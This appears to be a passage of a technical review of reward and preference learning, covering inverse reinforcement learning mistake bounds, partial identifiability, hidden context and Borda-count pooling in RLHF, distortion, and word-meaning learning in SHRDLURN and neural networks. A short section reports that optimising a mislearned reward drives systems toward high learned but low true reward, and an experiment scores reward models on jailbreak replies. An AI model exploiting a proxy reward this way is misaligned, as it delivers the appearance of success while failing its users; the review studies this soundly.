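With d features instead of two, each mistake shrinks the volume to at most e^(−1/(2(d+1))) of what it was. For two features, that is a cut of at least 15%. The shrinking has to stop eventually, because the agent never discards a reward that is within ε/2 of θ⋆ on every feature. Comparing the largest and smallest possible volumes limits the total number of mistakes to

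2d(d + 1) ln(4√d/ε),

which grows as d² log(d/ε).

With two features and ε = 0.1, the assistant makes at most 48 mistakes, regardless of how many drafts the user sends or in what order. If the user is ten times as exacting, the limit rises only to 76. The number of features has a larger effect. With ten features and ε = 0.1, the limit is about 1,065.

In the worst case, any algorithm makes a number of mistakes at least proportional to d log(1/ε). Amin and colleagues prove this with an adversary who asks about one feature at a time and sets R so that the agent has about an even chance of being wrong. Each answer halves the uncertainty about that feature, so the adversary can make about log(1/ε) passes through the d features and cause about d/2 mistakes in each pass.

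These limits assume that the user has one unchanging reward, notices every mistake larger than ε, and shows what the agent should have done. Amin and colleagues suggest that a flaw the user doesn't notice shouldn't count as a mistake. That is reasonable for flaws of style, but less so if the assistant has silently dropped a paragraph the user needed.

The demonstration also has to cover the point where the agent went wrong. If the person restarts the task from the beginning, they may never reach the situation that caused the error. Similarly, an assistant's user should correct the draft it got wrong, because a good revision of another draft may not address the mistake.

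### Few mistakes without knowing the goal

The limit on mistakes doesn't guarantee that the agent ever identifies θ⋆. If the same task comes up every day, the agent can please the person each time by copying the first demonstration, without learning which of many possible rewards explains it.

An agent that can choose its own tasks can identify the reward to within ε after a number of demonstrations proportional to log(1/ε). In Amin and colleagues' construction, the person can either stay in a situation or move to a reference situation whose reward is zero. The agent adds a known bonus or penalty for staying, so the person's choice shows whether the situation's own reward is above or below a particular value. The next task then halves the remaining range. One task can run this test for every situation at once, so seven tasks are enough to find every reward to within 0.01 on a scale from −1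 to 1.

Most assistants cannot choose their tasks, but they may not need to identify the person's reward function, because a wrong one that is slow to rule out seldom leads to a wrong act. Suppose a wrong reward function leads to the right act in 99 tasks out of 100. An agent that follows it will make its first mistake, on average, on the 100th task, and the person's demonstration after that mistake will rule the function out.

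A wrong reading of an instruction can take just as long to rule out and do much more harm. The reading "shorten it" is hard to rule out because it is plausible for most drafts, but if the user wants the grammar corrected, shortening the draft gives the wrong result every time.

| Share of occasions that fail to separate right from wrong | Average wait for one that does | Mistakes from a wrong reward that agrees in action | Mistakes from a wrong reading that is merely plausible |
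|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 1 | 19 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 1 | 99 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 1 | 999 |

The last column covers the case where the assistant starts with the wrong reading, keeps it as long as it is plausible, and never hears a complaint. If the user complained about the first shortened draft, the assistant could correct its reading then.

The two cases would differ even without correction. If the assistant only watches for the first 99 tasks and then acts on its own, a wrong reward with a = 0.99 has a 37% chance of not being ruled out by then. But it would lead to a wrong act in only one further task in 100, so the risk of a mistake on the next task is about 0.4%, the highest for any value of a. A wrong reading that is plausible for 99 drafts in 100 also has a 37% chance of not being ruled out after 99 uses. If the assistant prefers that reading whenever it hasn't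 been ruled out, the risk of spoiling the next draft is about 37%.

A frequent rival meaning and a nearly equivalent reward follow the same formula but have very different consequences. An assistant that learns from the user's edits is in the safer of these two situations, as long as the drafts stay similar.

### When the tasks change

The share a depends on the stream of tasks. A user who has sent only reports might switch to legal contracts, where shortening a sentence can change its meaning. A reward that agreed with the user's on 99 out of 100 reports may agree with it on few of the contracts.

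In repeated IRL, the limit on the agent's total mistakes holds whatever tasks arrive. The agent may make several mistakes in quick succession, but they all count towards that limit. The limit applies only while the person keeps correcting the agent. If a developer learns a reward from one set of tasks and then freezes it, nothing limits the mistakes on the next set.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out which differences between rewards no amount of data can reveal, and when that matters. They consider ambiguity harmless if every reward that fits the data leads to the same result in the intended use. This is true for most kinds of data when the environment stays the same and the aim is to find the best behaviour, but not for many kinds when the environment changes.

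For example, suppose an action leads to either of two outcomes with equal probability, and each has a true value of 1. A wrong reward that assigns them 101 and −99 has the same average, so it leads to the same behaviour, and observing the person can't reveal the error. If the first outcome's probability rises to 60%, the wrong reward gives the action a value of 21 instead of 1. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever the new environment's probabilities differ from the old ones, a reward that fits the old behaviour perfectly can give the actions any values.

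This seems to contradict the finding that two environments are enough, but the two results rest on different assumptions about what a reward can depend on. Cao and colleagues let it depend on the situation and the action. Skalse and colleagues also let it depend on the outcome, and they note that their strong result relies on this.

Comparisons can reveal more than behaviour here, because a person can compare the two outcomes directly. Unlimited comparisons between short stretches of behaviour would determine the rewards of all steps except those that can't happen in the training environment. This result assumes a formula in which people make more errors when two options are close in value, so the error rate shows how much better one option is. If people never made errors, their choices would show only how they rank the options. Real errors may not follow the assumed formula, and real data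 are limited.

In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) observe that when several rewards still fit the data, most existing methods pick one arbitrarily and treat it as the true one. They propose instead choosing the option with the smallest worst-case loss across all the rewards that fit.

Suppose the assistant still can't tell whether the user wants better grammar or a shorter text. Correcting only the grammar has a loss of 0 if the user wants better grammar and 10 if the user wants a shorter text. Only shortening the text has the opposite losses. Correcting the grammar and marking possible cuts has a loss of 2 in one case and 3 in the other. This third option isn't best for either goal, but its worst-case loss is 3 instead of 10. Lazzati and Metelli use this worst-case loss to measure how uninformative the feedback is for a given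 purpose. If the loss is too large, the assistant has to get more feedback before it acts or accept the risk.

### Features that always accompany the intended one

A rival with a = 1 on the training tasks is a familiar problem in machine learning. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) describes an example from CoinRun, a video game in which the coin is always on the right. Trained agents can confuse getting the coin with running to the right, because both goals produce the same behaviour as long as the coin stays there.

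Models of human preferences can make the same kind of error. Suppose the user compares pairs of drafts and always picks the one with better grammar, which also happens to be shorter every time. A reward model that scores only brevity then fits every choice.

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) is an early systematic study of such errors. It found that irrelevant features, inconsistent choices and missing information about the situation can all make a learned reward worse. In the example, a reward model given a draft's length but not its grammar would have little besides length to base its reward on.

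They also found that optimising a wrong reward generally pushes a system away from the situations in which it learned that reward. The system then gets a high learned reward but a low true reward. So the tasks can change even if the user's habits don't. For example, a system trained to maximise the brevity score would keep cutting until its drafts were much shorter than any the user had compared, and in those drafts brevity and good grammar no longer go together.

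This weakens the argument that a wrong reward is nearly harmless if it persists across many tasks. It is nearly harmless on the tasks that failed to expose it, but a strong optimiser tends to find others where it does harm.

### Learning the goal and the signals together

Mutual exclusivity can't help a learner that infers only one person's reward and has no signals to interpret, because it has nothing to exclude. Ordinary IRL therefore has no counterpart to the threshold at a\* = 1 − 2/(3W). The closest comparison is with systems that have to learn a goal and the meaning of a person's signals at the same time.

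*An intriguing AI paradigm* (Grizou, 2019) describes a robot that arranges cubes while a person comments on each move. The person can use any two words for "correct" and "incorrect", even "dog" and "cat". The robot is not told which arrangement the person wants or what the words mean. It relies on the person having one goal and always using the same word for the same judgement.

A puzzle in *The Open Vault Challenge* (Grizou, 2019) works the same way. A vault shows some digits in yellow and the others in grey, and the user presses a button to report the colour of the digit they have in mind. The buttons are unlabelled, and only the user knows which one means yellow. The vault tests each digit in turn against the presses. If the user is thinking of 7, they always press one button when the 7 is yellow and another when it is grey. When the vault tests the 3, it will sooner or later find the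 same button pressed for both colours.

Suppose there are two buttons, and a wrong digit has the same colour as the right one in a share a of rounds. If the buttons had labels, the wrong digit would survive n rounds with probability aⁿ. Without labels it also survives if it has had the *opposite* colour every time, since swapping the meanings of the buttons explains all the presses. Its chance of survival is therefore

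aⁿ + (1 − a)ⁿ.

When a is one half, the missing labels add only one round. But without labels, two digits that nearly always differ in colour are as hard to tell apart as two that nearly always match. If they always differ, no number of presses on unlabelled buttons can tell them apart, although one press on a labelled button would.

*Interactive Learning from Unlabeled Instructions* (Grizou, Iturrate and colleagues) shows this with an agent in a T-shaped world. The user wants the agent to go to one end of the crossbar and sends one signal for a correct move and another for an incorrect one. If the agent only moves left and right along the top, two explanations fit equally well: the goal is on the left and the first signal means "correct", or the goal is on the right and the first signal means "incorrect". This ambiguity resembles the candidate loop between two words.

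Moves up and down the trunk break the symmetry. Moving up is correct whichever end the user has in mind, so the agent can learn what the signals mean. The moves along the top then reveal the goal. The agent needs some situations where the same move is correct for every possible goal and others where the correct move depends on the goal, whereas a word learner needs only situations where the possible meanings differ.

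A known reward can provide the same kind of anchor. In *Interactively shaping robot behaviour with unlabeled human instructions* (2019), a robot can already learn from a reward or a person's evaluations, and has to find out what the person's pointing gestures mean.

Identifying one goal can also set off a milder version of the chain reaction that mutual exclusivity produces. The agent can then work out what all the earlier signals meant and use them to learn the next goal faster. Grizou and colleagues tested this with recorded brain signals from people judging whether each move was right. The agent had 25 possible goals on a five-by-five grid. In one run, it identified the first goal after 85 steps and the second 49 steps later, while a conventional system would have spent the first 400 steps on calibration.

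But the assumption that signals differ in meaning contributes little to this speed. In the vault example with random colours, dropping it would add only about one round, because with two signals there is little for it to rule out. It might contribute more for a user with a hundred phrases. Grizou and colleagues do not settle how a task's symmetry and size affect learning, so their work doesn't establish whether a sharp threshold would appear.

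Their method also assumes that the user pursues the goal competently. Every IRL method needs some such assumption, because a person who skilfully pursues one goal can behave exactly like a person who wants the opposite and always chooses badly. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) reports a 2018 impossibility result by Armstrong and Mindermann about learning people's goals and their way of choosing together. A learner that simply prefers the simplest overall explanation will always have some degenerate explanations available.

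Interaction-grounded learning breaks the symmetry with an assumption about chance. In the setting that Xie, Langford and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Interaction-Grounded Learning*, the system acts and receives some reaction, such as a gesture or a brain signal, without knowing which reactions mean approval. It looks for a way of acting and a way of reading the reactions that together make its apparent success as different as possible from that of random actions. The score is

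(true success − success of random actions) × (quality of the reading).

The quality of a reading is 1 if it is perfect and −1 if it is perfectly inverted. When an inverted reading is combined with the worst possible behaviour, both factors are negative, so their product is positive and the error looks like success.

Suppose the assistant can make ten different edits and only one is right, so random edits succeed 10% of the time. The correct solution scores (1 − 0.1) × 1 = 0.9, while the inverted one scores (0 − 0.1) × (−1) = 0.1, so the system chooses correctly. With only two possible edits, both solutions score 0.5 and the system can't choose between them. Xie and colleagues therefore assume that random actions are usually wrong. They also assume that the reaction depends only on whether the action was right. *Interaction-Grounded Learning with Action-inclusive Feedback* (2022) allows the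 reaction to depend on the action too, and again finds two opposite readings that can't be told apart without a further assumption.

A sharp threshold occurs where random actions succeed half the time. It differs in kind from the threshold for mutual exclusivity and resembles the noise limit for a learner that counts, because on the wrong side of it more data leads to the wrong answer. If a user is happy with nine of the ten possible edits, the correct solution scores 0.1 and the inverted one scores 0.9. The system would then learn to make the one edit the user dislikes, and would mistake the user's displeasure for approval.

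## When the same instruction means different things on different occasions

Until now, "clean this up" has had one meaning, which the assistant had to find. Suppose instead that the user means "correct the grammar" in 60 requests out of 100 and "shorten it" in the other 40, without ever saying which. Each time, the user picks one of two drafts from the assistant, and all the picks are used to train a single reward model. The data don't record what the user meant each time, so that meaning is hidden context.

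When an instruction's meaning varies by occasion, no single meaning is right, but the reward model still converges on one, and it may be the *less* common one. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) works out the rule behind this. The same mathematics applies to the other kinds of hidden context the paper considers, such as annotators with different tastes or labels collected under different instructions. Much of the later work on pooled preferences starts from this result.

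### From choices to scores

Most reward models learn from comparisons through the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each option a score u and assumes that people choose option a over option b with probability

e^(u(a)) / (e^(u(a)) + e^(u(b))).

Only the difference between the scores matters. If two drafts have equal scores, the user is equally likely to pick either. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring draft a 73% chance of being picked, and a lead of 3 gives it a 95% chance. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. If the user sometimes picks the lower-scoring draft, the model can only treat this as a mistake or a near-tie, not as a sign that the user wanted something else that day.

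Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, with hidden context and unlimited data, the learned scores rank the options by Borda count, an option's average chance of winning a comparison against the others.

The proof uses the fact that each option's predicted number of wins equals its actual number when the model fits best. If the model predicted too few wins for an option, raising that option's score would improve the fit. A higher score always means more predicted wins against the same opponents, so the option that won most often must have the highest score.

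This assumes that every pair of options comes up equally often and that the reward model can give each option any score. Other assumptions can lead to a different rule. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a 2025 result that RLHF follows the majority on each pair if only one evaluator labels each comparison.

### The switch at two thirds

Suppose the assistant has three drafts to offer:

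- A has correct grammar and its full length.
- B is half as long, with no corrections.
- C is slightly shorter, with no corrections.

When the user wants the grammar fixed, they prefer A, then B, then C, because cutting half the text also removes about half the mistakes. When the user wants a shorter text, they prefer B, then C, then A.

Let p be the share of requests that are about grammar, and suppose each draft gets a point for every other draft it beats. A beats both others in a share p of requests and neither in the rest, so it averages 2p points. B always beats C, and it beats A in a share 1 − p of requests, so it averages 2 − p. C averages 1 − p, which is always less than B's average. A therefore has the highest average only if 2p > 2 − p, which means p > 2/3.

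| Share of requests about grammar, p | Score of A | Score of B | Draft the pooled model ranks first | Requests that get their favourite draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.6 | B | 60% |
| 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.4 | B | 40% |
| 0.65 | 1.3 | 1.35 | B | 35% |
| 0.7 | 1.4 | 1.3 | A | 70% |
| 0.9 | 1.8 | 1.1 | A | 90% |

When p is 0.6, the user prefers A to B in most requests and A to C in most requests, but the pooled model ranks B first. No set of scores can fit all three pairs. The best fit predicts that B will beat A 58% of the time, although the user picks B over A only 40% of the time.

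B may be an acceptable answer, since it is always the user's first or second choice. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes the Borda count as favouring breadth of acceptability over depth of support. If the user loses as much going from first choice to second as from second to third, B gives them more value on average at p = 0.6. But if a half-length draft full of mistakes is nearly useless to someone who wanted the grammar fixed, A would be better.

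The switch point also depends on which drafts the developer includes. Without C, it would be at 1/2. With k slightly trimmed drafts like C, it is at (k + 1)/(k + 2). With eight of them, nine in ten requests would have to be about grammar before A came first. None of these extra drafts is ever the user's favourite, and they move the switch point only by adding drafts that B always beats.

Pooling does no harm when a pair of options has the same order under every intent. In the example, B ranks above C whatever p is. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) uses such agreement to learn shared safety preferences from people who disagree about other things.

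### How this differs from the thresholds in word learning

The threshold for mutual exclusivity affects only how fast the assistant learns. The switch at 2/3 has little to do with speed. Unless p is close to 2/3, a modest number of comparisons is enough to determine the order, and more comparisons won't change it.

The noise limit for a learner that counts is a closer match, because there too more data can strengthen a wrong conclusion. But that learner has a right answer to find, whereas here p is how often the user *intends* each meaning, so no single answer is right every time. Just above the switch, the assistant still sends the wrong draft for a third of requests.

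Mutual exclusivity doesn't help either. Suppose the assistant knows that "trim this" always means shortening, and therefore rules out shortening as a meaning of "clean this up". It then corrects the grammar every time. At p = 0.6 this happens to beat the pooled model, but at p = 0.3 it is wrong for 70 requests in 100. If the user also has a separate phrase for fixing grammar, strict exclusion leaves "clean this up" with no meaning at all. Ruling out meanings works when exactly one candidate is right, but here both are right some of the time, and the assistant can't work out which one applies to a given request from what the user's other phrases mean.

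### When pooling gives the best average

A system that must give one answer can reasonably aim for the highest average utility over all occasions. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the Borda order matches the order of average utility if hidden context makes each option's utility deviate from its own average independently of the other options and with the same distribution, under some further mild conditions. This could hold for a tired user who misjudges drafts at random, but it doesn't hold for changing intents, because wanting a shorter text makes B better and A worse at the same time.

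The Borda count can rank one option above another even when the other has a higher average value and most choices between the two favour it. In one of their examples, option a is worth 10 on 60% of occasions and 0 on the rest, b is worth 3 on 90% and 1 on the rest, and c is always worth 2. The averages are 6, 2.8 and 2, and on every pair most choices favour the option with the higher average. But b has the highest Borda count, 0.60 against 0.57 for a, because the count depends on how often an option wins and not on by how much.

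Even a better method can't always recover the averages from the same data. Suppose a is always worth 0, and b is worth 3 half the time and −1 the other half, for an average of 1. Now suppose b is instead worth 1 half the time and −3 the other half, for an average of −1. The user picks b half the time in both cases, so nobody can tell from the picks whether b is better or worse than a on average, which is another example of partial identifiability.

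*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) extended this impossibility result to people who make more errors when two options are close. It showed that direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a chatbot on comparisons without a separate reward model, also follows the Borda count.

In one of their examples, one type of user strongly prefers long summaries, another strongly prefers short ones, and a third slightly prefers medium ones. Long and short summaries have the highest average utility, but medium ones win about 50.3% of comparisons against each of the others. A single user whose wishes vary in the same way would keep getting medium-length summaries.

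They then tested how much the choice of options matters, using 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys. They estimated how much each political group liked each answer and varied how often each answer appeared in comparisons. Varying the mix could change the Borda ranking for 306 questions, and the top answer for 136 of them. So the switch in the "clean this up" example can also happen with preferences estimated from real surveys, although about four questions in five kept the same ranking however the mix varied.

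### How much pooling can cost

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure the possible loss by a method's distortion, which is the highest average utility that any answer could achieve divided by the average utility of the method's answer, in the worst case. A method with a distortion of 2 might achieve only half of the highest possible average utility.

In their setting, utilities run from 0 to 1, and a number β says how reliably people choose what is better for them. At β = 5, a person picks an option worth 1 over a worthless one 99.3% of the time. If each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

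(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)),

which is about 2.5 at β = 5.

A strong preference and a weak one can look alike in comparisons. Suppose about 20% of people get a utility of 1 from option a and nothing from any other option. The remaining 80% get nothing from a and 0.1 from each of the others. Every comparison then comes out at 50–50. Option a's average utility is about 0.20 and every other option's is about 0.08, but you can't tell from the comparisons which option is a.

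Gölz and colleagues prove that RLHF can do worse than this limit. At β = 5, their upper bound on its distortion is about 6.4, provided training can move the chatbot to any answer. Real training usually keeps the chatbot close to its original behaviour. With that constraint, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with β, and it has no upper limit for some ways of choosing which pairs to compare.

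A method called Nash learning from human feedback achieves the best possible guarantee in all these settings. It looks for a mix of answers that no other mix beats on average in direct comparisons. In the "clean this up" example, it would choose A whenever p was above 1/2.

An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026), in *Differential Voting*, designed training losses that make a reward model follow other classical voting rules. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) proposes representing groups in proportion to their size. An assistant that applied this to intents would send A for a random 60% of requests and B for the rest. The user would get their favourite draft 52% of the time, compared with 60% if the assistant always sent A, but each intent would sometimes get its favourite.

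When p is 0.6, none of these rules can give the user the favourite draft in more than 60% of requests, because they all ignore the occasion.

### Learning that an option's value varies

As a remedy, Siththaranjan and colleagues propose learning a distribution of utilities for each option instead of one score. One version learns a mean and a variance, and another learns the probability of each of ten utility levels. Training makes a random draw from the chosen option's distribution likely to be higher than a draw from the rejected option's. A wide distribution suggests that something outside the data affects how good the option is.

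Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on a public dataset of chatbot replies in which annotators chose the more helpful reply in some comparisons and the more harmless one in others. At first, the reward models could predict the criterion from the user's request, because the harmlessness comparisons mostly involved harmful requests. The researchers therefore had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite criterion. Because this relabeling created part of the hidden context, the results probably overstate its effect in the original data.

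They then gave each reward model pairs of replies to "jailbreak" requests, which are meant to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help, and counted how often it scored the harmful reply higher.

| Reward model | Prefers the harmful reply | Agrees with people about which reply is more helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness labels only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness labels only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, pooled | 25.1% | 68.2% |
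| Both, with ten utility levels | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| The same, judged by its low end | 13.4% | 66.2% |

In the last row, each reply is scored by the bottom 1% of its distribution, which penalises replies that are good by one criterion and bad by the other. This nearly halved how often the pooled model preferred harmful replies, but slightly reduced accuracy. Using the distributions without this scoring didn't help. With the same scoring, the mean-and-variance version's rate fell less, from 30.5% to 20.3%.

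The method also detected when the two kinds of labels were mixed. The mean-and-variance version could attribute 0.89 of the variation in utility to the visible text for the helpfulness labels and 0.77 for the harmlessness labels, but only 0.53 for the two combined.

Asked to "clean this up", an assistant that is cautious in this way would favour a draft that is acceptable under either meaning, perhaps one with corrected grammar and a few cuts. It still wouldn't know which meaning the user meant this time.

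Real preference data contain a lot of this variation. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2024) found that annotators disagreed in over 30% of examples across two datasets. In a sample of these disagreements, unclear requests contributed to 20% to 22%, and different preferences about reply length contributed to 38% to 44%. Standard reward models scored one reply above the other by about as much when annotators disagreed as when they agreed. Learning distributions from every annotator's label made it easier to tell the two kinds of example apart.

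A 50–50 split between two options can arise in several ways. In *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) consider three: everyone picks at random, half of people firmly prefer each option, or nobody has a preference but the form makes them choose. A developer might average out the noise in one case, personalise in another and ask a question in the third. Saravanan and colleagues prove that anonymous two-way choices can't distinguish these cases.

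Asking each person twice shows whether people consistently differ from one another. If they do, two answers from the same person disagree less often than answers from two different people. For example, if half of people always pick A and half always pick B, answers from different people disagree half the time, while one person's answers never do. Letting people decline to choose shows when they have no preference.

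When an assistant has only one user, the intended meaning can vary between requests rather than between people. To get two choices that reflect the same intent, the assistant would have to ask twice about the *same request*. Choices the user makes in different weeks may reflect different intents, so grouping them by user doesn't help.

### Using what the assistant can see

If something the system can observe correlates with the hidden meaning, the system can learn separate preferences for each situation. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, give a simple case with two replies and two equally common types of user, where each type values a different reply at 1 and the other at 0. Any fixed choice of reply gives an average utility of 1/2, while a system that can see each user's type can raise the average to 1.

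Their algorithm handles groups that overlap and needs only one comparison from each user. They tested it on people's ratings of four coffees, simulating one comparison per person. The average distortion for the worst-served group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning without groups. They also prove that the worst-case guarantee can't improve when the visible information is unrelated to what people want.

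Knowing who the user is doesn't show what "clean this up" means if the same person uses it both for shortening and for fixing grammar. The assistant needs information that changes with the occasion, such as the draft's length, its recipient or the previous message. Suppose the user means shortening for reports and fixing grammar for letters in 90% of requests. An assistant that learned this rule would send the draft the user prefers 90% of the time, compared with at most 60% without it. The assistant would need enough examples of each situation, so dividing the data into too many situations would make learning slow again, as it is for rare phrases.

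*Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (2024) splits the task into two steps, specifying the context and then judging replies within it. Its datasets include pairs of replies for which a reasonable change of context reverses which one is preferred. *AllotNet* (2026), a model of moral judgements about humanitarian aid, instead learns several sets of weights and uses recorded features to determine how much each set counts.

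### Separating the intents without seeing them

The system can also assume that there are a few distinct intents and learn which responses suit each one and how common it is. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2024) does this for types of annotator. The method starts with a rough model of each type. It estimates the probability that each annotator belongs to each type, retrains the models with these probabilities as weights, and repeats both steps. To apply it to "clean this up", the system would group the choices by request instead of by annotator.

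One choice between two drafts per request isn't enough to identify a mix of intents. Suppose the user ranks three drafts A, B, C on half the requests and C, B, A on the other half. In every pair, each draft then wins half the time, just as it would if the user picked at random. If the user instead picks the best of all three, A and C each win half the time and B never wins, whereas random picking would choose each draft a third of the time.

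Chidambaram and colleagues show that one choice per person among three options is enough to identify the whole distribution of preferences. This result requires an unlimited number of people, options that vary widely, and rewards that are weighted sums of known features, such as relevance and style.

Without such features to connect one set of options with another, the system needs more information from the user. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) reviews results for a standard model of full rankings. Under that model, two intents can't be identified from rankings of three options. They almost always can be from rankings of six, but few users would rank six drafts every time they wanted something cleaned up.

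Several comparisons within one request would also help, as they would with Saravanan and colleagues' problem. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, calculated how many comparisons are needed to rank options correctly by average utility. The system must sample many combinations of user and task, and for each combination the user compares the same two options repeatedly. If Δ is the smallest gap in average utility between any two options, a simple method needs at least on the order of 1/Δ² repeats per combination. Better methods need only on the order of log(1/Δ), and no method can do better than that. One of their algorithms stops early at random and uses a constant number of repeats on average.

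Even a few repeats can be hard to get. Aiyer and Shao note that an early dataset from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers, had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each. They also treat repeated answers as independent in their calculation, so someone with a weak preference would sometimes choose differently. A real user who had just chosen the shorter draft would probably choose it again a minute later, however weak the preference was. The second choice would confirm which meaning the user had in mind, but not how much it mattered to them.

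## Systems that learn a user's phrases from feedback

If "clean this up" has one meaning, an assistant could learn it by showing the user several results and noting which one they pick. Wang, Liang and Manning tried this in *Learning Language Games through Interaction* (2016) with a game called SHRDLURN. The program started with no knowledge of language and had to learn the meaning of whatever commands its player typed.

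The player sees a row of stacks of coloured blocks and a goal arrangement hidden from the program. The player types a command in any words they like. The program ranks the actions the command might mean and shows the arrangement each would produce, and the player scrolls down the list and picks the one they wanted. A hundred people played, each with a fresh copy of the program. They typed 10,223 commands and picked a result for 8,874 of them. Most players used English, but one used Polish, and five others made up their own languages.

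### One result, several commands

The player's pick shows which arrangement they wanted, but not which action they meant. If the leftmost stack is the only one with a red block on top, "remove the red block" and "remove the leftmost block" give the same result. The program therefore gives some credit to every action that would have produced the chosen arrangement. On a later board with the red block on a different stack, the two actions give different results, so the player's pick can show which one they meant.

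Some wrong meanings were never tested on a board where they would give the wrong result. For example, a few players numbered the positions, though the program had no concept of numbered positions. It could take "pos" to mean rightmost and "pos 1" to mean leftmost, which worked as long as the player referred only to the two ends. For a player who referred only to the ends, the top confounder frequency is 1.

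A rival meaning of this kind does no harm while the system holds it, because it produces the arrangement the player wanted. Similarly, a nearly equivalent reward usually leads to the right action.

### "Remove red" and "remove cyan"

Wang and colleagues noticed during development that the program learned more slowly than they had hoped. After a player typed "remove red" and picked the matching result, the program linked both words to removing red blocks. When the player next typed "remove cyan", the program still linked "remove" to that action, so it ranked removing red blocks first. A person would probably assume that someone who wanted the red blocks gone would have said "remove red" again.

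To imitate this, they gave the program a pragmatic listener, which interprets a phrase by considering what else the speaker could have said. Their worked example starts from the program's literal reading of the two phrases:

| | Remove red blocks | Remove cyan blocks | Another action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal reading of "remove red" | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Literal reading of "remove cyan" | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
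| Chance that a speaker who wants this action says "remove red" | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Chance that a speaker who wants this action says "remove cyan" | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Pragmatic reading of "remove red" | 0.46 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Pragmatic reading of "remove cyan" | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.38 |

The middle rows come from dividing each literal probability by the total for its column. The total for removing red blocks is 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4, so a speaker who wants red blocks removed says "remove red" with probability 0.8/1.4 = 0.57. The last two rows come from dividing each of those numbers by the total for its row. The probability that "remove cyan" means removing red blocks falls from 0.60 to 0.24.

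The program still hasn't determined what "cyan" means, since removing cyan blocks is only as probable as the other action. It has only become less likely to give a new phrase a meaning that an old phrase already expresses. This is a soft form of mutual exclusivity, because no meaning's probability drops to zero and later evidence can raise it again.

The arithmetic would be the same if the second phrase were "delete red". The right reading would fall from 0.60 to 0.24, and the program would rank it last. Wang and colleagues accept that their model is wrong for players who use synonyms. They expect the error to fade as the program sees more examples of each phrase, but a short game may not provide enough of them.

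### Ten players got nearly all the benefit

Wang and colleagues measured how often the program's first choice was right, over a single pass through each player's commands. They ranked the players by how little each had to scroll.

| Players | Without the pragmatic listener | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Best 10 | 48.6% | 52.8% |
| Best 20 | 47.8% | 49.8% |
| Best 50 | 44.9% | 45.8% |
| All 100 | 33.3% | 33.8% |

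The gain, calculated by subtracting one row from another, was uneven. The ten best players gained 4.2 percentage points, the next ten gained nothing, and the other 80 gained about 0.1 of a point on average. The method could even hurt players who were imprecise or inconsistent.

Synonyms are one likely reason, since players who avoided them tended to do better. Some players also became more consistent, for example by giving up "discard" and using only "remove". But synonyms can't explain the whole pattern, because 22 of the 100 players never taught the program a real language. They typed things like "how are you" while scrolling to the right answer, so no assumption about word meanings would have helped with them.

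The gain may not come entirely from mutual exclusivity either. The version tested on people's commands also favoured actions the player had often wanted before, which is a prior over intents. The published figures don't separate the two effects.

The experiment supports a mild preference for one meaning per phrase when a user has settled habits. It provides little evidence about how much a common competing meaning delays learning. Wang and colleagues didn't vary how often two meanings gave the same result, and they measured accuracy within one game instead of the time needed to learn every phrase. Most commands came up only once. Someone could look for a threshold by fixing the player's phrases, varying the share of boards on which the red stack is also the leftmost from 50% to 99%, and counting the commands needed to tell "red" from "leftmost".

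### Whether neural networks make the assumption unprompted

Wang and colleagues had to build in the preference for giving each word its own meaning. Gandhi and Lake (2019), in *Mutual exclusivity as a challenge for deep neural networks*, found that ordinary neural networks learn the opposite preference, even from data in which every word has its own meaning.

Gandhi and Lake used 100 words and 100 objects, paired one to one, and trained each network on 90 of the pairs. They then gave it one of the ten remaining words and added up the probability it assigned to the ten remaining objects. A learner that had noticed the one-to-one pairing would score 1, and an untrained network that spread its guesses evenly would score 0.1. They tried over 400 networks, and almost all ended up giving most or all of the probability to objects that already had names. Thousands of extra training pairs didn't help.

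The cause is the usual training objective, which rewards a network for giving the right answer a high probability. The ten spare objects are never the right answer during training, so giving them any probability lowers the reward, and the network learns to give them none.

In *Deep daxes*, Gulordava, Brochhagen and Boleda (2020) showed that the assumption appears once words have to compete for objects. They trained networks on the mother–infant recordings that Frank and colleagues had used. The test paired a new word with a scene containing two familiar objects and one new one, so guessing would be right 33% of the time.

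| What competes during training | Network picks the object closest to the word | Network asks which object the word suits better than other words do |
|---|---|---|
| Objects, for each word | 37% | 80% |
| Words, for each object | 67% | 78% |
| Both | 87% | 90% |

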